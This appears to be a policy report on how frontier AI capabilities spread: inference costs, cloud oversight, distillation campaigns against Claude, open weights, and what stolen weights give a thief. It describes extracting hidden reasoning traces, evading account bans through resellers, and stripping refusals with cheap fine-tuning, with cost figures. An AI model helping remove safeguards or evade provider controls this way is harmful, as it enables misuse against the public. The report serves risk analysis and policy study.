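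Someone with a stolen copy of one model would benefit from only part of this decline. Better chips and software make the same weights cheaper to run, but smaller or more concise models save money only for people who switch to them. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, hardware alone will take almost six years to cut the cost of running a fixed model tenfold.

Falling prices limit how long a government's restriction on running models can work. If losing access to the best chips makes a capability ten times as expensive, Epoch AI's range implies that the price falls back to its original level in 12 to 17 months. High training costs cause a similar but longer delay.

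### What two results cost in 2026

At least one AI capability that worries governments is cheap enough for almost anyone to use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network so far, which has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every run without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

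Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model more access at the start than AISI intended. Because of these limits, the $168 is not the price of breaking into a well-defended company. AISI still treats the result as a minimum for what the model can do.

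The same test supports Epoch AI's view on prices. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, also succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but its median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. The newer version cost about 60% less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertises better results with fewer output tokens.

The second result cost much more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of model use, with occasional guidance from one researcher. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system was at risk, and the larger key sizes remain impractical to break.

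An attacker looking for such a weakness might have to pay several times as much, because the $100,000 is the cost of a project that succeeded. If one project in five succeeded, the expected cost of a success would be $500,000. Checking the results can also require expert labour. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on a second result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

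A company or a state could afford either price, and an individual could afford $168. In the network test, the choice of model mattered more than the budget. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. For a single attack of this kind, keeping the newest model away from an attacker is a more promising control than making it expensive to run.

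A thief would pay more than a customer to run the same model, but not enough to change this conclusion. A hosting company spreads the cost of its chips over many users, while a thief with one task must pay for all the chips that hold the model. The thief would pay about $1,000 to rent 32 chips at $2 an hour for 15.4 hours, assuming those chips can hold the model and run it at the same speed.

### One harmful task or thousands of agents

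Ord's argument works better for someone who wants to run many agents continuously. At $168 for 15.4 hours, one GPT-6.2 Astra agent costs about $11 an hour, or $96,000 a year. Ten thousand of them would cost nearly $1 billion a year. If that price covers the cost of the computing, and chips rent for $2 an hour, each agent uses at most five or six chips. All ten thousand would need up to 55,000 chips and 68 megawatts, similar in scale to a large training cluster.

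The table applies Epoch AI's range of price declines to these three uses. It assumes that the required level of capability stays the same.

| Use | Cost in 2026 | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising AISI's test network once | $168 | $17 to $34 | $2 to $7 |
| A project like the one on HAWK | $100,000 | $10,000 to $20,000 | $1,000 to $4,000 |
| 10,000 agents running for a year | $960 million | $96 million to $190 million | $10 million to $38 million |

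As with training costs, that assumption fits a single harmful task better than a contest with a rival. A state in such a contest needs to run many copies of the newest models, and will probably keep spending as much as it can on inference even as the price of each capability falls.

Attacking many networks separately also doesn't require a large fleet of chips. Compromising 1,000 networks like AISI's would take 15,400 agent-hours and cost $168,000. An attacker could run 1,000 agents at once on up to 5,500 chips and finish in less than a day, or run ten agents on about 55 chips and finish in around nine weeks. A shortage of chips slows this attacker down, which gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it doesn't prevent the attacks. The shortage matters most when an actor needs a lot of work done quickly, as in a military campaign or a race to develop better AI.

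### What cloud companies can see and refuse

Cloud companies sell two services that differ greatly in how much the company can see of what its customers do. In the first, the company hosts a model and the customer sends it requests. The host knows which model is running and can examine the prompts and answers, unless it has promised not to. It can also filter dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model.

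In the second service, the provider rents out chips and the customer installs their own software and weights. The provider knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It can also measure power use and network traffic. But it does not normally read the customer's files or prompts, so it may not know that a customer is running a stolen model, or one with its safeguards removed. The provider can still check identities, limit the number of chips, demand an explanation for a large order and cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

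These powers work better against large fleets of chips than against single tasks. An order for 55,000 chips stands out and few companies can fill it, whereas using a few dozen chips for a day attracts no attention. Even the HAWK project, which cost about $1,700 an hour, would have needed no more than around 800 chips at $2 per chip per hour. It would have used a fifth as many chips as the K2 training example, for less than three days instead of five weeks. A reporting rule designed to detect frontier training runs would not detect it.

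Lowering the threshold would catch more of these projects, but also many harmless ones, because the pattern of chip use doesn't reveal the purpose of the work. Security firms break into their clients' networks to test them, and academic cryptographers try to break proposed standards before anyone relies on them. To tell such work from a crime, a provider would need to know who the customer is and whether the target's owner has agreed, which even a full record of chip activity wouldn't show.

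Customers can also use other providers. Training a large model works best with many closely connected chips, while separate agents can run in different places and accounts. Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective as more companies can supply inference compute. One provider's refusal stops a determined customer only if the other providers apply the same rules and share enough information to recognise someone who has split an order between them.

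### Chips that the user owns

When a model runs on its user's own hardware, no provider can verify the user's identity, keep records or end the service. AISI warns that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. In a typical cluster, 32 H100 chips draw about 40 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect.

Otherwise, a government can intervene only when chips are sold. US export controls can block a sale but can't track a chip afterward, and a chip remains useful for years. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a few dozen are enough to run one copy of a large model. Even a strict limit on new sales would therefore leave many owners able to carry out a single harmful task.

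States with their own data centres don't need foreign cloud companies, but a shortage of chips still limits them. Chips that are running agents can't be used for training, so China, whose chip production is far behind Nvidia's, would have to choose between running more agents and training its next model.

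## How do capabilities spread without any theft of weights?

A shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model someone can run, but it does much less to stop other models from gaining the same abilities. Developers can train on the answers of a rival's model, learn the rival's methods from publications and former employees, or rebuild the software around the model. They can also download a model whose maker has released the weights. Even perfect security against theft would leave all these routes open, because none of them requires breaking into a server.

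### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them, usually by supervised fine-tuning. In an older form, from 2015, the student matched the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to models don't reveal enough for this, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so copiers work from the text alone.

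A model's answers are more useful for training a copy when they show its reasoning. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student model almost nothing to imitate. A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers, contains the intermediate steps, including mistakes and their corrections. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the data would be very hard to train on without these traces.

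American developers therefore hide the traces or show only a summary, but this protection sometimes fails. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reports that researchers found a flaw at OpenAI that exposed reasoning traces and could make distillation cheaper.

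Once a copier has the answers, training on them costs little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the text needed to distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model at around 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion weights, one pass over that text takes:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At the price and utilisation assumed for Kimi K2, this costs about $1,700. The copier also has to obtain the answers and start from a student that someone has already pretrained. DeepSeek used models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family as students, with these results:

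| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion weights nearly matched its teacher on MATH but scored 22 points lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Small models seem to learn problem-solving methods from a teacher more easily than broad knowledge.

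### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

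Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that control large numbers of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The numbers grew over the following months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives totals for five developers:

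| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. This gave them realistic prompts, which Lambert considers the hardest part of such a dataset to obtain. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude.

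Some developers did more with Claude than copy its answers. Alibaba had it help build environments for reinforcement learning, and Z.ai had it write tasks, create tests and grade other models' work. A good software-engineering task can cost thousands of dollars, so this kind of help can save money in reinforcement learning, where copied answers are less useful.

### The joint advisory and the responses to it

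Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy.

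The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure also leaves out the experiments before the final run, so it would have understated DeepSeek's spending even without distillation.

Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had appeared that January, so the two could only have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

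The agencies also assert that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an accusation similar to one a White House adviser made in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied that Fable had become public only 15 days before K3's launch. Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June, so Moonshot could have had up to five weeks. That is still very little time to collect data, train on it and release a model. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed to particular laboratories targeted its Opus models. The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore much stronger than the evidence that K3 owes its abilities to Fable.

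The companies have said little in public. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Anthropic accused it in a June letter to two US senators, according to a news report carried by Euronext. None of the six firms answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, while a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Shen reports that several AI experts argued on X that training on a model's outputs isn't theft, because nobody holds copyright in them.

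Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and favors export controls against China, so outside support for its claims matters. Some comes from OpenAI, which told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits, according to Just Security.

### How much capability does distillation transfer?

The number of exchanges measures how hard a company tried, but is a poor measure of how much it gained. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives MiniMax and Moonshot a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, so that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were enough for an experiment but too few to have much effect. But its traffic in two weeks of July was 80 times larger, so that judgement no longer covers everything it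 collected.

Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is between a tenth and a quarter as much text as Moonshot used to pretrain K2, though nobody outside Alibaba knows how much of that data the company used.

Epoch AI tries to estimate how much training compute distillation saves. On GPQA, models distilled from R1 matched models with several times their pretraining compute, and on MATH they matched models with a hundred or more times as much. Epoch AI doesn't trust results from single benchmarks, so it also looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of their training tokens, and distillation was one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.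 Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by far more for a narrow one.

A several-fold saving on compute would not close the gap with the leading developers, because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Reinforcement learning limits what a developer can gain by copying another model's answers, because it adjusts a model's weights according to that model's own attempts, and another model's attempts cannot take their place. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects copied answers to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs some examples to start from. The developer then goes through a long process of filtering data and reinforcement learning. As developers spend more on that process, copied answers contribute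 a smaller share of the final result. The strongest model is often not the best one to copy from, and copying from some models unexpectedly makes the new model worse.

Anthropic is more worried. In its own experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use, even with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a student model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic gives no figures for these findings, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the finding about dangerous subjects is right, a developer can't prevent these capabilities from spreading just by blocking questions on those subjects.

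The evidence as a whole doesn't support the agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese development. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the model may have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. The Kimi models also contain engineering that Moonshot documented and tested itself. Interconnected, a technology blog, predicts that an end to distillation would temporarily set back the laboratories that rely on it, and would hurt small independent ones more than large technology companies.

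### Can anyone stop distillation?

A provider can make distillation slower and more expensive by looking for suspicious patterns, banning accounts and checking identities. But when Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Safeguards on a particular subject can be more effective. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. One company's safeguards therefore do less to stop capabilities from spreading when a rival sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

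The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that providers share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that any customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

Osmonbekov (2026) points out that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. Anthropic argues that restrictions on chips still help, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. But training on the copied answers is a small part of the copier's task. If Moonshot had trained K2 on 400 billion copied tokens, the top of the February estimate, the run would have cost about $180,000, or less than 3% of K2's pretraining cost. Chip controls hinder the later reinforcement learning more. Interconnects adds that buying answers from an American model uses American computing power without importing any chips, and is much easier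 than smuggling them.

### Leaked and published know-how

A training recipe consists largely of decisions that can be described briefly. Moonshot needed several trial runs to learn that doubling K2's attention heads wasn't worth the extra computation. Anyone who knows that result can pass it on in one sentence, while K2's weights fill about a terabyte. An engineer who has worked on a training run remembers many such results, including the ideas that failed, and no security system can remove those memories when the engineer leaves.

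The best-documented criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024. According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case is evidence of how easily documents leave a company, but because the files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres rather than how to build a particular model, it does not show how much a rival can gain from them. In 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI, though a lawsuit's allegations are weaker evidence than a conviction.

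Competitors also learn without anyone breaking a rule. Researchers talk to each other, change jobs and work backwards from published results. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a very rough estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Knowing that an approach works can help a follower, which can then concentrate its effort there.

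MiniMax and Z.ai learn from the leaders but still have to run many experiments of their own. Even a company with a complete recipe has to pay for a training run, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Leaders also learn from followers, particularly those that publish their methods, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

A developer can slow these leaks by telling fewer employees about each discovery, at some cost to its own research.

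### Why scaffolds are easy to rebuild

A scaffold spreads more easily than a recipe because using it requires no training run. The main parts of a scaffold are a loop that calls the model, connections to tools, a store for notes and a set of written instructions. A programmer who has read a description can write these parts, try them on a task and fix what fails. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on tuning for two models, which gives an idea of the labour involved.

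Users may not even need to rebuild a scaffold to switch models. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach kept Anthropic's coding software and his existing configuration, but used a routing service to send the requests to Moonshot's model. The combination worked, though K3 felt slow at first.

Attack software has spread in the same way. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had set up Claude to carry out most steps of its break-ins. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Free software reproduced much of the scaffold. Some attackers may have arrived at the design independently, which would make secrecy even less useful.

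These attackers still needed a capable model. The ones in Anthropic's report used Claude, so Anthropic could ban their accounts. An attacker who runs the same scaffold around a downloaded model faces no such risk.

### Open-weight release

Publishing weights transfers everything in them at once, including the results of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that a developer can't recall a released model, and that users can cheaply fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

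Developers can also train their models on the answers of open models, which show their full reasoning and can be used without fraudulent accounts. The American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself, then began fine-tuning it on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. American companies forbid using GPT or Claude this way. If Moonshot's models were trained on Claude's answers, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling and Cursor's Composer through a legal download.

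### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the lag by choosing a level of performance and counting the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI now uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models was still roughly constant.

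Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's most precise recent figure, which Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited in testimony to a House committee. The figure compares countries, but it is a reasonable approximation of the lag between open and closed models because many of the leading open models are Chinese. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the open GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind Claude on short cybersecurity tasks, but it did worse on the long network attack.

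Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports two other estimates of the lag. Stanford's AI Index found that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality, while David Sacks, a former White House adviser, put the U.S. lead at six to nine months.

Part of the disagreement is over whether benchmarks make the followers' models look better than they are. Interconnects believes that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are, because good scores bring them attention. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more likely to suit particular tests and do worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge. A White House memo from April 2026 similarly warned that distilled models could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according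 to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

GLM-5.2's trouble with the long network attack fits this view. But Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on an index that combines several tests and placed second to it on office work, so tuning for one benchmark can't explain all of its performance. Planners can reasonably assume a lag of about half a year for broad ability and a longer one for long tasks. The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has moved towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered.

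### Which routes bypass pretraining?

| Route | Main cost to the recipient | Typical speed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Access to the teacher, then $1,700 to $180,000 of training in the examples above | Days to collect data, months to build a competitive model | The provider, in part |
| Know-how | The recipient's own training run and some experiments | Months | The developer, until the method leaks or someone publishes it |
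| Scaffolds | Days to weeks of programming | Under a year to spread among attackers | Almost nobody |
| Open weights | Hardware to run the model | Immediate on release, about half a year behind the frontier | The developer, before release |

Only open-weight release bypasses pretraining completely. The recipient gets the finished result and can start improving it the same day.

Distillation and know-how make training cheaper. But a student model needs its own pretraining before it can learn much from a teacher, and know-how is useless without the computing power to apply it. Distillation and know-how therefore help companies and states that already train models, and limits on chips still affect those recipients. When an open base model is available, however, distillation needs no new pretraining run, and a small group can afford it.

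A scaffold does not replace any pretraining, because its value depends on the model inside it. For a small group, the most important route combines several others in sequence. A company uses thousands of accounts to distill a closed model, adds its own reinforcement learning and publishes the weights. The group then downloads the weights and adds a free scaffold.

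## What could a thief do with stolen weights, and what would still be missing?

A thief who takes a closed developer's weights gets frontier abilities immediately, without paying for the training that produced them. Open-weight releases offer similar abilities about half a year later. But the weights are only one part of the system that customers of a closed model use, and the thief has to find or rebuild the rest.

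### What a theft delivers

| Part of the system | In the stolen weights? | What a thief could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities from pretraining | Yes | Use them |
| Abilities from post-training | Only in a finished model | Repeat the post-training if the theft yielded a base model |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Only in a finished model | Remove them |
| Filters and account checks | No | Do without them |
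| Scaffold | No | Use free software or rebuild it |
| Software for running the model | No | Adapt free software |
| Chips | No | Rent or buy them |
| Training recipe, data and staff | No | Hire people, run experiments or steal again |
| Later versions | No | Steal again or train a successor |

Existing software can fill several of these gaps. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists five programs that can already run the company's open-weight model. But a thief would need skilled engineers to adapt one of them to a closed model's unpublished design.

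A thief with stolen weights would still lack the training code and data, which are hard to replace. Özcan and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can't reproduce it from scratch without them. A thief could likewise copy and alter the model but not repeat the work that would lead to its successor, so the stolen weights would lose value as open models catch up.

What a thief can do also depends on which version of the model they take. A pretrained base model has usually had no training to refuse requests, but it also lacks the abilities that come from post-training. For a frontier model, the missing reinforcement learning may now cost more than the pretraining did. A finished model is useful immediately, and the thief's main task is to remove its refusals.

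### The cost of running one copy

Kimi K2.5 can stand in for a stolen model, because Moonshot has published its size. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, it has 1.04 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the calculation is:

- Memory needed: 1.04 × 10¹² weights × 1 byte ≈ 1.04 terabytes
- Memory on sixteen 80-gigabyte chips: 16 × 80 gigabytes = 1.28 terabytes
- Rent at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour: $24 to $48 an hour

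The spare 240 gigabytes hold the text the model is working on. Thinking Machines' advice for Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, suggests that this margin is realistic. Inkling's weights fill about 490 gigabytes at half a byte each, and Thinking Machines recommends at least 600. The same proportion would give K2.5 almost exactly 1.28 terabytes.

Running the model for a full day would cost about $600 to $1,200, assuming one byte per weight, which is more than the model needs. *GSQ* (2026), a paper on compressing models, notes that Moonshot stores K2.5 at four bits, or half a byte, per weight. At that size the model fits on eight chips, which rent for $12 to $24 an hour. The paper also compresses most of the weights to two bits. This smaller version largely keeps K2.5's performance in reasoning and coding but does worse on graduate-level science questions.

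Much the same is true of bigger models. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes. With the same margin for working memory, K3 would need 24 chips, which would cost $36 to $72 an hour in total.

### From one copy to a million agents

A thief may also want to train the model further. Few studies of small fine-tuning runs report how long they took, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, do. They fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $68. For K2.5, the same amount of text would take:

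6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the 25% utilisation assumed for K2's pretraining, this costs about $130. The run on the smaller model achieved only about 10%, and at that rate the cost for K2.5 would be about $320. Training needs more memory than running a model does, so the thief would rent more chips for a shorter time.

A training programme on the scale of Cursor's Composer models is far more expensive, at $20 million to $77 million by the earlier estimates.

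The cost of running a million agents at once depends on how many can share a copy of the model. If each copy runs on sixteen chips and serves 100 agents, the fleet needs 160,000 chips and costs $2.1 billion to $4.2 billion a year. It also needs about 200 megawatts, about twice the capacity of China's Horinger data centre. Agents on long tasks keep more text in memory, so perhaps only ten could share a copy. The fleet would then cost ten times as much and need 1.6 million chips, about 8% of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

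| Step | Cost | Small group | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | $24 to $48 an hour | Can do it | Can do it | Can do it |
| Small fine-tuning run | $130 to $320 | Can do it with the right skills | Can do it | Can do it |
| Composer-scale training | $20 million to $77 million | Can't afford it | Can pay, but suppliers may refuse | Can do it if it has the chips |
| A million agents for a year | $2.1 billion to $42 billion | Can't afford it | Out of reach for all but the largest | Possible for a few, at the expense of other uses |
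| Train a successor | Hundreds of millions of dollars, plus staff and recipe | Can't afford it | Only with its own research programme | Slow without a recipe |

A thief who wants to carry out one harmful task needs only the items in the first two rows. Ord argues that weights are less worth stealing when a model needs a lot of computing power for inference, and that argument applies to the fleet of agents.

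A company that sold a product built on stolen weights would also risk being caught, which the costs don't include. Users might recognise the model, as they recognised Kimi in Composer 2, and the legal consequences could be severe. The company could still use the model internally, where fewer people would see it.

Small groups, too, are limited by more than money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One group might have $1,000 for a day of computing but nobody who can get an unfamiliar model to run, while another might run the model easily but lack the laboratory experience to act on its answers.

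### What a stolen model adds to a free one

Theft is worth the trouble only if the stolen model can do something that a downloaded one can't. In July 2026 that was clearly true in cybersecurity. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared Kimi K3 with leading American models whose external safeguards had been switched off, as they would be in a thief's hands. Their results are in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

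| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | Up to 7 in 10 |
| Software flaws turned into the most severe kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

These tests were preliminary, and the simulated network had no active defenders. But the difference on the most severe attacks is too large to be chance, so a thief would have gained an ability that no open model then offered. UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations, so someone who wants to use K3 for hacking may have no refusals to remove.

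### How cheaply refusals come off

Other models do refuse, but refusals protect them only while the developer controls the weights. OpenAI tested this on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a short extra stage of training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, while it kept its performance on GPQA.

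They don't price that stage separately, but other evidence suggests that it can cost very little. O'Brien and colleagues report that safeguards added after pretraining have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Their own run of 10,000 steps cost about $68, so 50 steps would cost about 34 cents, and 50 steps on K2.5 would cost under $2. Most of the expense is the skilled work of setting up the run and checking the result.

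When someone removes the refusals from an open model and shares the result, anyone can use it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, counts thousands of these altered models on the download site Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. In a pilot study, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on such models. A thief who keeps a stolen model secret has no ready-made version to download and has to remove the refusals without one.

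People can weaken a closed model's refusals without stealing its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and argues that restricting open models therefore leaves the underlying weakness in place. This is a fair criticism of rules that cover only downloads, but a company that hosts fine-tuning can still monitor customers and cut them off, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out.

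### Did worst-case fine-tuning add dangerous abilities?

Removing refusals exposes what a model can already do. A thief might also try to train new dangerous abilities into it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous such training could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a budget of several million dollars, who couldn't train such a model from scratch but could do substantial further training. A well-funded company with stolen weights would also fit this description.

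For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on expert questions, including ones about mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three.

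Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser, and a smaller part to greater ability. The cybersecurity results support this explanation. The original model never refused in those tests and the browser rarely helped, so there was little to gain from either. Training on 264 hacking puzzles raised the score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Three other methods, including fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, added no more than four percentage points.

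The model's failures in cybersecurity were mostly general ones, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which probably left little for a specialised training run to add. A thief with a finished frontier model would be in a similar position, while one with a base model would have much more to gain from further training.

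The result also depends on the budget. Cursor's training runs cost several times as much as the attacker OpenAI imagined could spend, and they improved K2.5 considerably at coding. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple. They also estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

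OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, which OpenAI defines in biology as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. One recommendation that METR considered urgent was to publish clear criteria for "High", but OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally and didn't share them. The review also excluded attackers with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result.

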